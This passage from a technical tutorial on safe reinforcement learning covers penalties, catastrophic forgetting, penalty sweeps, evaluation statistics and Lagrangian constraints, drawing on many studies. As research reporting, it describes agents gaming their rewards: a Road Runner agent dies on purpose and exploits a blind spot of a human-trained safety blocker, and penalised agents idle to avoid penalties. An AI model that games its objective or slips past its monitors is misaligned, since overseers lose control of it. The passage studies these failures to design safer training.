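To counter this forgetting, Lipton and colleagues propose training a second network, a classifier, to recognise states that are close to a catastrophe. After each catastrophe, the algorithm copies the last few states before it into a danger memory. The number of states it copies is called the fear radius. States further from any catastrophe go into a safe memory, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. Its output F(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the fear radius. Catastrophes are rare enough for the danger memory to keep all of them, and half of every training batch comes from that memory, so the classifier keeps training on old catastrophes however long ago they happened.

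The agent then learns from a modified target:

new target = ordinary DQN target − λF(s′)

Here λ is the fear factor, which sets the size of the penalty, and s′ is the state after the step. If the step ends in a catastrophe, the target is the reward minus λ. With λ = 40, a classifier rating of 0.5 for s′ lowers the target by 20. The algorithm raises λ gradually from zero because this made training with large values more stable.

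In Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, and all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 attempts at the game. Cart-Pole needed a longer radius. With a short one, some agents survived for millions of steps but others kept failing. In the bad runs, the classifier gave a warning only for the last five moves before a failure, when the state was already irrecoverable. When Lipton and colleagues extended the radius to 20, intrinsic fear far outperformed the plain DQN.

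The method assumes that the best policy rarely visits danger states. This is true of the hill, where a good player stays well back from the edge, but not of a pit that the agent has to jump. The balanced batches add to the problem by exaggerating the danger of states that are usually safe. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, one jump in 100 ends in a fall, and the take-off is always among the last five steps before a fall. Take-offs then make up a fifth of the danger memory but only about a hundredth of the safe memory. In a balanced batch, dangerous take-offs outnumber safe ones by 20 to 1, so F is about 0.95 at take-off, although the true risk is 1%. The agent therefore receives a penalty of nearly λ even when it jumps successfully.

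Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much ordinary reward an agent can lose in this way. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the original best policy is in a danger state with probability at most ε, then the policy that is best under the fear penalty earns at most λε less ordinary reward per step, on average, than the original. This is because the penalty lowers the original policy's average reward by at most λε, and the new policy's penalised reward must be at least as high as the original policy's. The new policy's ordinary reward is no lower than its penalised reward, since the penalty only subtracts.

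In a level where the best policy spends 5% of its steps near pits, a fear factor of 0.5 gives a maximum loss of 0.025 reward per step. A fear factor of 40 raises that maximum to 2, which is more than the whole range of rewards, so the limit is uninformative. The limit also doesn't guarantee anything about how many catastrophes remain, because it covers only reward. A second result shows that the loss due to classifier errors shrinks as the classifier gets more training examples.

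### Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway

Lipton and colleagues also tried intrinsic fear in three Atari games, labelling every lost life as a catastrophe and using a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. The agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward than a plain DQN in all three games, but the effect on catastrophes varied.

In *Asteroids*, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more and died less. In *Freeway*, a chicken has to cross a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. The plain DQN got no reward in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. The plain DQN had never learned to cross, so it had nothing to forget. The result suggests that an early warning about traffic speeds up learning, which is a separate benefit from preventing forgetting.

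In *Seaquest*, reward rose but the catastrophe rate stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way of playing in which trading lives for points is worthwhile. That explanation would be consistent with the general rule for choosing C, since a fear factor of 0.5 penalises danger fairly lightly.

It is also hard to tell how much the classifier contributed in any of these games. The modified target subtracts λ at the catastrophe itself, which is an ordinary penalty that the plain DQN did not receive. Testing a DQN with the penalty but no classifier would have shown how much the classifier added.

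On the toy problems, Lipton and colleagues also tested a simpler way to prevent forgetting. They drew catastrophes from the memory more often during training, but this did no better than the plain DQN. *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022) reports more success with a related idea. In an obstacle course with spikes that give negative rewards, agents learned the course early and later forgot it, whether they sampled their memory evenly or favoured records with large prediction errors. The suggested reason is that as the agent explores less, its memory fills up with similar routes from the usual starting point, and the network fits those too closely. Keeping separate stores of the experience leading up to chosen events, and drawing part of each batch from them, avoided the problem.

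### Forgetting in newer agents

The experiments on *Pong* and Adventure Seeker used algorithms that researchers have since improved on, but forgetting remains a problem. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures it with a method that doesn't depend on the task. The method updates a network on examples drawn from its own predictions. These examples teach the network nothing new, so if it forgot nothing, its predictions would on average stay the same. The predictions do change, even when the network learns from data whose distribution stays constant.

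Reinforcement learning is an extreme case, because each change in the policy also changes the data the agent collects. In a DQN agent learning Cart-Pole, Sanati and colleagues found that forgetting rose and fell with the agent's prediction errors. In other learning tasks, they found that networks trained most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting. Suppressing forgetting completely may therefore slow an agent's learning.

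*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the agent's memory matters. Three agents were trained to park a simulated car in four kinds of parking space, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. PPO and Drama (an agent that learns a model of its environment) lost most of their skill at the first kind of parking soon after the task changed. SAC, an off-policy algorithm with a memory of a million steps, kept its skill until about step 1.25 million. By then, data from the first task had shrunk from half of the memory to a quarter.

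When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks together from the start, all three agents did about as well on each task as agents trained on that task alone. The networks were therefore large enough to hold all four skills, and lost them only because the older examples were no longer in the training data. The study measures successful parking and doesn't count crashes separately, so the loss of skill it shows may not mean more violations. Still, the result is a practical reason for the designer of a platform game to keep levels with pits in the training mix after the agent has learned to jump over them.

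PPO can't easily reuse old data, so Nolle and colleagues tried elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. EWC reduced the average drop in success on earlier tasks by the end of training from 90 percentage points to between 76 and 82, depending on the settings.

It is also hard to predict how much an agent will forget. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody has yet quantified how forgetting in reinforcement learning depends on the similarity between tasks. A designer therefore can't calculate how many pit-free levels an agent can practise on before it needs to see a pit again.

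### A pit in a new place

An agent that remembers its training perfectly can still fail when the hazard moves. Leike and colleagues tested this with a second gridworld, where the agent must cross a bridge over a lava lake to reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step loses the agent 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The researchers kept the layout fixed during training, then moved the bridge one cell up or down for the test.

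A successful crossing would have given a positive return, but Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, which scores −100. These averages already exclude the worst quarter of training runs, so a few failed runs don't explain the result. Missing information doesn't explain it either, because the agents' input included the contents of every cell, and so the lava's new position.

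The agents failed because their training never required them to use that information. In a single fixed layout, "avoid cells with lava" and "go right along the third row" lead to the same moves and the same reward, so training does not favour the first rule. A larger penalty would not change this, because neither rule touches lava in that layout. In the platform game, an agent that has seen only one pit may learn to jump after a certain number of steps, or next to a certain bush. If the designer then moves the pit, the agent will jump in the wrong place.

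The most direct solution is to vary the position of the pit during training, so that only an agent that responds to the pit itself can avoid it. Leike and colleagues deliberately didn't do this, because the test layout would then have been another example of what the agent had practised. They suggest that the agent could instead learn to sense the hazard and react to it, or choose the route that keeps furthest from the lava in the training layout, so that it can tolerate small changes to the layout. The second approach doesn't work for a pit that the agent has to jump.

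### The same rule in a new task

Violations can also rise when the task changes but the hazard doesn't. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a series of household tasks, such as turning a tap and pressing a button. A coffee mug stood nearby, and tipping it counted as a violation in every task. One of the agents used CPO, an algorithm that maximises reward subject to a limit on violations. Its violations jumped when its task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned.

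Coursey and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, which fits the second jump better than the first. When the arm first met the button, it had never learned to press it without tipping the mug, so the first jump more likely happened because the arm's safe movements around the tap didn't carry over.

They also tested a penalty directly. Their Safe EWC agent modifies PPO by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each violation and using EWC to reduce forgetting. The robot arm results below are averaged over tasks and five runs.

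| Method | Tasks completed | Total cost of violations |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC (EWC and penalty) | 14% | 25,014 |

EWC alone unsurprisingly didn't make the arm safer, because without a penalty the arm hadn't learned to avoid the mug and EWC had no such behaviour to preserve. Adding the penalty greatly reduced violations and avoided the jump when the task changed. But the arm then completed only 14% of its tasks, and an arm that does less has fewer chances to knock over a mug. The figures are also noisy, with a standard deviation larger than the average cost for each of the first three methods.

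The penalty did better in another test, where a simulated cheetah had to run below a speed limit while the researchers repeatedly removed and restored its legs. Adding the penalty to PPO with EWC cut the cost of violations from about 6,400 to 390, and the final reward fell by only about a fifth. Coursey and colleagues didn't test the penalty without EWC, so it isn't clear how much EWC's protection against forgetting contributed.

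*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that adapt to a new place without changing their weights, which avoids overwriting what they learned earlier. The network takes the agent's recent history as part of its input and uses it to adjust the agent's behaviour. In one test, the agent enters a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles, in a kind of layout it didn't meet in training, and has to work out where the obstacles are from the penalties it receives. The results suggest that the agent can adjust its behaviour to a stated limit on these penalties in unfamiliar grids, but it still has to hit obstacles in each new grid to find out where they are.

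### The Road Runner exploit

A program that detects catastrophes can also fail in unfamiliar situations, and in *Road Runner* the agent had an incentive to find them. Reinforcement learning agents often discover that dying at exactly the right moment on Level 1 lets them repeat part of the level. They earn more by repeating Level 1 than by struggling with Level 2, so they learn to die on purpose.

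The first Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained seemed to prevent this, and the agent rarely died for most of the early training. But after 16 million frames, it was dying almost as often as an unsupervised agent. Videos showed that the agent had found a new version of the trick. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker presumably had few examples of that position, which looks different from the rest of the game, so it let the fatal actions through. The actions it missed also brought no penalty, so the agent could still gain from dying.

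The agent did this by trying actions at random, and the reward reinforced whatever the Blocker missed, so the agent didn't need to understand the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

In *Pong*, the Blocker was much more reliable. It also worked on agents it hadn't trained with, including a DQN agent and an A3C agent that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The catastrophe in *Pong* is a single, simple event in one part of the screen, while in *Road Runner* an agent can die in many ways.

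### What the labels cost

The Blocker can only learn from catastrophes that a person has labelled, and good agents attempt very few. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In *Pong*, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes, so collecting them took about 4.4 hours. Catastrophes were this frequent only because the agent had just begun to learn. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

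Where the agent goes also affects which examples the human can label. In *Space Invaders*, the agent starts on the left, and once the human had blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and produced no examples for the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that labelling would have taken 70 hours, and solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

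The hazards in *Montezuma's Revenge* are spread over many rooms. If walking off any ledge counted as a catastrophe, an agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. They suggest that the person could take a break while the agent is in familiar rooms and return when it is about to enter a new one. This is safe only if the program that calls the person back detects every unfamiliar danger, or blocks the action until someone has checked it.

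## Measuring falls against completed levels

A penalised agent can fail by falling into the pit or by never trying to cross it. The designer has to measure both falls and completed levels, because an agent that rarely falls may never finish a level, and one with a high score may still fall often. Both should be measured over enough episodes and training runs that the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

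### Four measures

To judge a penalty, a designer needs four numbers for each agent:

- Violations per episode after training, which the designer gets by freezing the network and counting falls in new episodes.
- Total violations during training, which matter most if falls damage real equipment.
- Task completion, the share of new episodes in which the character reaches the flag.
- The original return, meaning the game's own reward without the penalty and before any clipping.

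A low training total can mean only that the agent hasn't learned the task yet. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated cheetah to run under a speed limit. Three of their comparison algorithms had no violations in the first 100,000 steps because they hadn't yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit. After a million steps, or 1,000 episodes, each had broken it in 108 to 378 of those episodes. Totals are therefore comparable only between agents trained for the same number of steps, and only when considered alongside what those agents learned to do.

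The original return can't replace task completion as a measure. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) lists Atari games, including *Road Runner* and *Seaquest*, in which simple exploration is enough to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. In the platform game, an agent could collect every coin on the near side of the pit and stop there.

Averages can also hide how violations are distributed across episodes. If the character can climb out and fall in again, ten falls in 100 episodes could mean ten episodes with one fall each or one episode with ten. *SHAPO* (2026), which tests a training method of the same name on simulated robots, reports the upper percentiles of cost per episode as well as the average. The ordinary methods and SHAPO both reduced the average cost, but only SHAPO consistently reduced the cost in the worst episodes.

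### Why the penalised return misleads

The penalised return is the easiest number to plot because the algorithm already maximises it, but it combines falls and completed levels into one total, so very different agents can have the same return. In the pit example, with a penalty of 40, jumping and taking the detour both have an average return of 5, although the agent that jumps falls five times as often. With a penalty of 290, taking the detour and standing still both average 0, although the agent completes 98 levels in 100 on the detour and none by standing still.

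The penalised return can rise while the agent gets worse at its task. With C at 400, an agent that learns to stand still instead of jumping improves its average return from −31 to 0, but goes from finishing 90% of levels to finishing none. A graph of the return would look like successful training.

Comparing penalised returns across different penalties is also misleading. An agent that always takes the detour averages 3.8 when C is 100 and 1.8 when C is 200, even though its behaviour is the same. The simplest solution is for the code that subtracts C to also keep a total without it, and to record whether each episode ended at the flag, in the pit or at the time limit.

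### What 300 episodes without a fall prove

Suppose a trained agent plays 300 episodes and never falls. Its true fall rate could still be above zero. If the agent falls in a fraction p of episodes, the probability of seeing no falls in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

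This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 episodes the limit is about 1%, and for 3,000 it is about 0.1%. An agent that falls in 1% of episodes would get through 300 without a fall about one time in 20.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, evaluates each final policy over 128 episodes. A policy with no violations in those episodes could still have a true violation rate of about 2.3%, which is higher than the 2% risk on the detour. Three falls in 300 episodes give an estimated rate of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. This result also doesn't show that the agent is less safe than another with no falls in 300 episodes, because if two equally safe agents have three falls between them, one agent will have all three a quarter of the time.

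The rule assumes that the episodes are independent. If neither the game nor the agent is random, 300 attempts from the same start will be identical. The designer needs to vary the starting point, the layout or the timing, and the limit then applies only to that kind of variation.

The number of agents the episodes come from also matters. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents with each method. They used ten-episode tests to pick one saved copy of each agent, then played 1,000 further episodes with each copy. Ten episodes are far too few to judge safety, because an agent with a 10% fall rate gets through ten without a fall about 35% of the time.

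If all ten agents are safe throughout the 10,000 episodes, the upper bound on their average violation rate is about 0.03%, but the bound for any one agent is 0.3%. Even with ten safe agents out of ten, the training method could still produce an unsafe agent in up to 26% of runs. A designer who plans to retrain the agent therefore needs more seeds, because extra episodes with the same ten agents won't lower that 26%.

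### Sweeping the penalty

The practical way to choose C is to train agents with a range of penalties and compare them. The penalties should rise by a roughly constant factor because the right order of magnitude is usually unknown. A reasonable set for the pit example is 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000.

Increasing the penalty tenfold at each step would be too coarse. The detour is the best policy only for penalties between 40 and 290, and the values 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 all miss that range. The designer would see only agents that jump and agents that stand still, and might conclude that no penalty produces a careful agent. Increasing the penalty about threefold at each step can't miss a range that wide. A penalty of zero is also useful because it shows how often the agent falls and how many levels it finishes when nothing discourages it from trying.

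Each penalty then needs several training runs with different random seeds. Eight penalties with ten seeds each make 80 runs. One of Folkers's Mario experiments took about 24 hours, so 80 such runs would take about 80 days on the same hardware, run one after another. Using two or three seeds for the whole range and ten for only the most promising penalties needs less computing time.

The most useful graph has falls per 100 episodes on the horizontal axis and completed levels on the vertical axis, with one point per trained agent and a colour for each penalty. Careful, successful agents appear at the top left and reckless ones further to the right. Agents that never attempt the level appear at the bottom left. One point per agent is better than one per penalty because an average can differ from the result of every agent in the group. For example, if five agents finish every level and five never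 move, the average completion is 50%.

Ma and colleagues found a similar problem in 100 random gridworlds. They tested several fixed safety settings, and with each one the average cost was below the limit from the second episode on. But the number of policies that broke the limit kept rising. The same setting was too weak for some grids and too strict for others.

The designer should set the rule for choosing between penalties before seeing the results. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example. The researchers tested eight weights on violations, from 0.3 to 1,000. They first found the largest weight up to which the average return stayed above 75% of its value at a weight of zero. Among the weights up to that one, they kept those whose return wasn't clearly lower than at zero, allowing for two standard errors, and chose the one with the fewest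 violations. In one task, no weight met the rule, so they used 0.3, whose return came closest.

For the platform game, the same rule could use completion instead of return. Its weakness is that noisy results make it more lenient. With few seeds, the standard error is large, so even a big drop in completion may not count as clear. After choosing a penalty, the designer should also train new agents with it and report their results, because the best of eight noisy results is partly due to luck.

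The number of combinations in a sweep grows quickly with the number of kinds of unsafe state. Eight values for each of three penalties make 512 combinations, before any repeats. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a grid search of this kind for a navigation task, with 3 million training steps for each combination. When the rules included staying out of lava, which was often in the agent's way, most of the trained agents broke the rules or navigated poorly.

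### A margin with no clear best value

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, kept the size of the penalty fixed and varied the margin near the boundaries where it applied. In two of their tasks, the agent had to keep a ball near a moving target inside a region with sides of length 1. In the other two, it had to steer a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. The episode ended if the ball left the region or the spaceship touched a wall. The agent received −1 in the ball tasks, or −1,000 in the spaceship tasks, whenever the ball or spaceship entered the margin.

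The tests covered six margins from 0.08 to 0.23, with ten runs each. At every margin, a significant share of evaluation episodes ended in a violation. The best margin was different in each task, and there was no clear trend from narrow to wide. Wide margins also penalise good play. In the three-dimensional ball task, a margin of 0.23 leaves only about 16% of the cube free of penalties, and the target can appear inside the penalised zone.

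Dalal and colleagues compared the best margin for each task with a safety layer. Before training the agent, they trained a small network to predict how an action would change the distance to each boundary. The layer then altered the agent's action by the smallest amount that would keep the agent at a safe distance. Agents with the layer had no violations in any of the ten runs of each task, and they learned faster. In the spaceship tasks, only agents with the layer learned a reasonable policy.

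The comparison favoured the penalty because it reused the runs in which the chosen margin had done best. However, the safety layer's count of zero violations excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that supplied its training data. Those episodes stopped at the first violation, so some of them presumably had one. The size of the penalty was also fixed within each task, so the sweep can't rule out that a different penalty would have worked.

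The spaceship results also illustrate the problem with penalised returns. Dalal and colleagues report "highly negative" returns for the penalised agents, but the spaceship's original reward is 1,000 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. The reported returns must therefore include the penalties, so they don't show how often the spaceship reached its target.

### Too weak at 0.1, too strong at 10

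Ma and colleagues tested a range of values for κ, a setting related to the penalty. Their agent plans with a learned model of the environment and has to keep its predicted cost below a limit. The algorithm adds κ times the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost. A larger κ therefore makes the agent more cautious but, unlike the penalty, doesn't subtract anything from the reward.

They tested four fixed values of κ on the speed-limited cheetah and on a racing game in which the car must never skid. They also tested a version that raises κ after an episode over the limit and lowers it after an episode under the limit.

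| κ | Cheetah: return | Cheetah: episodes over limit (of 100) | Racing: return | Racing: episodes over limit (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 80 | 26.9 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 70 | 35.4 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 0 | 6.2 | 30.3 |
| 10 | −37 | 0 | 1.0 | 52 |
| Adjusted during training | 1,456 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93.3 |

Most of the change happened between κ = 0.1 and κ = 1, where the cheetah went from breaking the limit in 70 episodes to never breaking it, and lost 38% of its return. At κ = 10, its return was lower than that of an agent taking random actions, which averaged −29. In the racing game, κ = 10 was worse than κ = 1 on both measures, so more caution didn't always make the agent safer.

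Ma and colleagues say in one place that the adjusted version had far fewer violations than every fixed value, but their figures show that κ = 1 had fewer in both tasks. With κ = 1, the driving was hardly better than random, which averaged 3.9, but the cheetah had clearly learned to run. The adjusted version earned a third more return than κ = 1 with the cheetah, but had about two violations in 100 episodes. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a violation is.

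### Penalties of 1 and 1,000

Yun and colleagues used a plain penalty, subtracting either 1 or 1,000 from the reward for every step outside the safe region, and trained with SAC. They compared the results with their own method, PS2-RL, which uses the equations of motion to correct any action that would leave the agent without a safe way back.

In one task, a simulated vehicle follows a winding line that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but it has to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. In the other, a drone flies a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a ceiling it mustn't cross. The agent can't follow either path perfectly without crossing a limit. The tracking errors below are averages over the middle half of the ten training runs. An episode counts as safe only if every step was safe.

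| Task | Method | Safe episodes | Tracking error | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 8.12 m |
| Lane | Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | none |
| Lane | PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | none |
| Drone | Penalty of 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 0.62 m |
| Drone | Penalty of 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 0.004 m |
| Drone | PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 m | none |

A penalty of 1,000 made both agents almost completely safe. It increased the drone's tracking error by only 14%, and the drone's worst violation was 4 millimetres. It doubled the vehicle's error, but the vehicle was still attempting the task, since its error was below the figure of about 1.77 metres that driving straight down the middle of the lane would give. Another safe method in the comparison, which filters actions with a hand-built rule, had an error of 1.75 metres, so it was probably doing little more than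 driving down the middle.

A penalty of 1 was too small for the vehicle. Under the reward function, staying at the edge of the lane at the widest point of the line loses about 7.6 points per step in sideways error alone, while leaving the lane loses 1. A penalty of 10 or 20 per step might have been enough, though this rough estimate ignores speed and heading. Yun and colleagues show that PS2-RL tracked better than a very large penalty at the same level of safety. They tested nothing between 1 and 1,000, so their results don't show how well the best penalty would have done.

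### How to recognise idling

An agent is idling if it avoids the penalty by not attempting the task. It may stand still, walk back and forth, or run against a wall. It rarely falls and completes few levels, and its episodes are long because almost all of them run until the time limit. A reckless agent also completes few levels, but its episodes tend to be short and end in the pit.

In Ma and colleagues' racing experiments, one of the comparison methods was PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty during training. It skidded in about 101 of the first 200 episodes and in none of the next 800. The car had learned to stay where it was, so its average return was −3.2, lower than for random actions. Judged by violations alone, it would look like an agent that had mastered safe driving.

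Partial idling is harder to see, but the number of violations per completed task can help reveal it. In Coursey and colleagues' robot arm test, the agent with the penalty had far fewer violations than plain PPO, but more for each task it completed. This ratio can't replace separate counts of violations and completed tasks, because it is useless for an agent that completes nothing.

A penalised agent may have a low completion rate because of the penalty or because it failed to learn the level. The designer can check by training the same agent with C set to 0. If that agent finishes the level and the penalised one doesn't, the penalty is the likely cause. If neither finishes, the experiment provides very little evidence about penalties.

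### Mario against the pipe

Folkers's 2024 bachelor's thesis is an example of this last problem. Folkers set out to test whether using a separate "backup" policy near hazards would make an agent safer while it learned the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* Mario could only run right, or run right and jump.

To detect pits, a program looked at the top two rows of pixels of the ground in front of Mario. The ground always has the same colour, so any other colour in those rows meant a pit. A similar test found Goombas, the game's walking enemies, by the colour of their feet. When Mario came within 20 pixels of a hazard, on a screen shrunk to 84 pixels across, the backup policy took over with a different reward:

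−20 + 0.01 × game reward + 0.99 × distance to the hazard

This is a proximity penalty, which grows from almost nothing 20 pixels away to about 20 points at the hazard. Like any penalty for being near the edge, it also applies during a good jump. Folkers compared it with a version without the −20, which rewards Mario for distance instead, and with agents that had no backup policy.

After 15,000 episodes, the agents had nearly identical death counts, with one exception. The agent that combined an ordinary policy with the proximity penalty died less often. It had learned to jump over the first Goomba and then run against a pipe until time ran out. On a graph of deaths alone it would be the safest agent in the thesis. (Folkers lists only enemies and pits as causes of death, although the game also takes a life when the clock reaches zero.)

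The penalty may have caused this behaviour, as Folkers suggests, but the evidence is weak. No agent learned to play the level, with or without the penalty. In longer runs, training often collapsed into a policy that almost always chose the same action. Mario can't jump again until the player releases the jump button, so an agent that always chose to run and jump got stuck at the first or second pipe. The level's pits come after the pipes, so the pit detector makes no difference to an agent stuck at a pipe. Two runs with identical settings could also end with very different policies.

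Folkers attributes the failure to the learning algorithm, which updated the network after every step using data from a single copy of the game. Measuring the effect of the proximity penalty would require an agent that can finish the level without it.

### Pitfall!

In *Pitfall!*, the penalties for holes and logs are part of the game, and treasure is rare. *Go-Explore* (2019) counts only 32 positive rewards in 255 rooms, and notes that the many small losses discourage agents from exploring. An agent that stands still scores 0, more than one that explores, falls into a few holes and finds no treasure.

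*Fast Exploration with Simplified Models and Approximately Optimistic Planning* (2018) reports that no previous method had earned any positive reward in the game without human demonstrations. Its own method did, but it relied on extra information about the objects on the screen, which the researchers extracted from the console's memory and the image. The game is also hard for people, whose reported scores range from 3,662 to 47,821.

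Later agents did much better. A comparison in *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (2019) lists scores of −3 and 0 for two agents and between 8,400 and 18,756 for four others. These scores come from different papers, so small differences between them don't mean much, but the gap between 0 and 8,400 is too large to dismiss. *Never Give Up* (2020) also reports high scores in all the Atari games that are hard to explore.

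A score near zero is consistent with idling, but an agent that wandered without meeting a hazard or a treasure would score the same. The later agents explored differently from the early ones, while the game's penalties stayed the same. The method in *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* stores routes that lost points as well as routes that gained them, and sends the agent back along them to rarely visited places. The agent can therefore pass through a stretch of small losses to reach treasure. *Never Give Up* trains a policy that keeps exploring throughout training.

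A simpler way to help an agent find rewards is to start it near them. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) trained DQN agents from positions saved during human play. In *Private Eye*, another game with rare rewards, the agent collected most of the rewards near its starting points and learned to avoid objects that reduced its score, even fast and unpredictable ones. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where dying doesn't reduce the score and the researchers added no penalty for losing a life, the agent collected nearby rewards but didn't learn to avoid monsters.

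The two games differ in other ways, and these are observations of play rather than counts of violations. But the observations suggest that an agent can learn from penalties without idling if it can also reach a reward. If an agent in the platform game refuses to cross the pit, the designer can start some training episodes on the far side, near the flag, and gradually move the start back. If the agent then crosses the pit from the normal start, C wasn't too large.

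## When to use a constraint or block the action instead

Finding a good penalty C with a sweep takes at least one training run per value, and the sweep doesn't prevent falls while the agent is learning. Constraints and shields address these problems. A constraint requires the designer to state how many falls are acceptable, and the training algorithm then adjusts the penalty to meet that limit. A shield requires a separate component that blocks actions that would lead to a fall.

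### A limit instead of a price

A constrained Markov decision process leaves the reward alone and adds a separate cost, which here is 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a limit d on the expected cost. The problem is then to

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected cost. If a fall ends the attempt and there is no discounting, J_C is the fall rate, so d = 0.05 allows falls in 5% of attempts.

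Many methods for this problem combine the two quantities into one, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is non-negative. The algorithm maximises L over policies and minimises it over λ. For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximises J_R − λJ_C, which is the penalised return with λ in place of C.

A Lagrangian method changes λ during training:

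new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier λ changes. The penalty for a fall goes up when the agent falls more often than the limit allows, and goes down when it falls less often. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the special case where η is zero, so λ stays at the value the designer chose.

### The pit with a limit of 5%

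In the pit example, jumping earns 9 points with a 10% risk of falling, and the detour earns 5.8 with a 2% risk. If the risk is limited to 5%, the best policy chooses at random, jumping with probability 3/8 and taking the detour otherwise, which earns 7.0 points on average. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) note in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary decision process always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but a constrained one may not.

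The right multiplier here is 40, the penalty at which jumping and the detour are equally good. It also gives how much less the agent would earn under a stricter limit. If the limit were one percentage point lower, at 4%, the agent would jump in a quarter of its attempts and earn 6.6, which is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 points less.

A fixed penalty can't single out this mixture, but a moving multiplier gets closer. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 100, and the agent switches immediately to whichever option is best for the current λ (jumping if they are tied). While it jumps, its fall rate is 0.05 above the limit, so λ rises by 5 per update. Once λ is above 40, the agent takes the detour, its fall rate is 0.03 below the limit, and λ drops by 3 per update. The multiplier ends up repeating the sequence

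45, 42, 39, 44, 41, 38, 43, 40

The agent jumps in the three rounds where λ is 38, 39 or 40 and takes the detour in the other five, so it jumps 37.5% of the time.

The average over training is therefore right, but neither policy is right on its own, because one falls twice as often as the limit allows and the other earns 1.2 points less than it could. A designer who saves the network at the end of training gets whichever policy was current. A policy-gradient network changes gradually and outputs probabilities, so it may settle near the mixture, but it may also keep swinging past it. A DQN agent that always takes the action with the highest value can't play the mixture with a single network. The designer can reduce the swings with a smaller η or with damping, which adds a term that responds directly to the latest violation rate. The designer can also keep several saved networks and pick one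 at random for each attempt.

A limit can also lead to idling. If the designer sets it at 1%, which is below the detour's risk, the best policy takes the detour in half its attempts and stands still in the other half. It earns 2.9 points and satisfies the constraint.

### The argument from Safety Gym

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that constraints solve two problems with fixed penalties. One is that a designer can't work out before training which penalty corresponds to a given standard of safety. The other is that a fixed trade-off doesn't deal with violations during training, even if the final policy is safe.

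The pit example supports the first objection. The designer would have to know the risk and reward of both routes to arrive at a penalty of 40, but could set a limit of 5% without any calculation. The second objection is fair, but a Lagrangian method doesn't resolve it. If λ starts at zero, the agent initially faces no penalty, and λ rises only because the agent falls.

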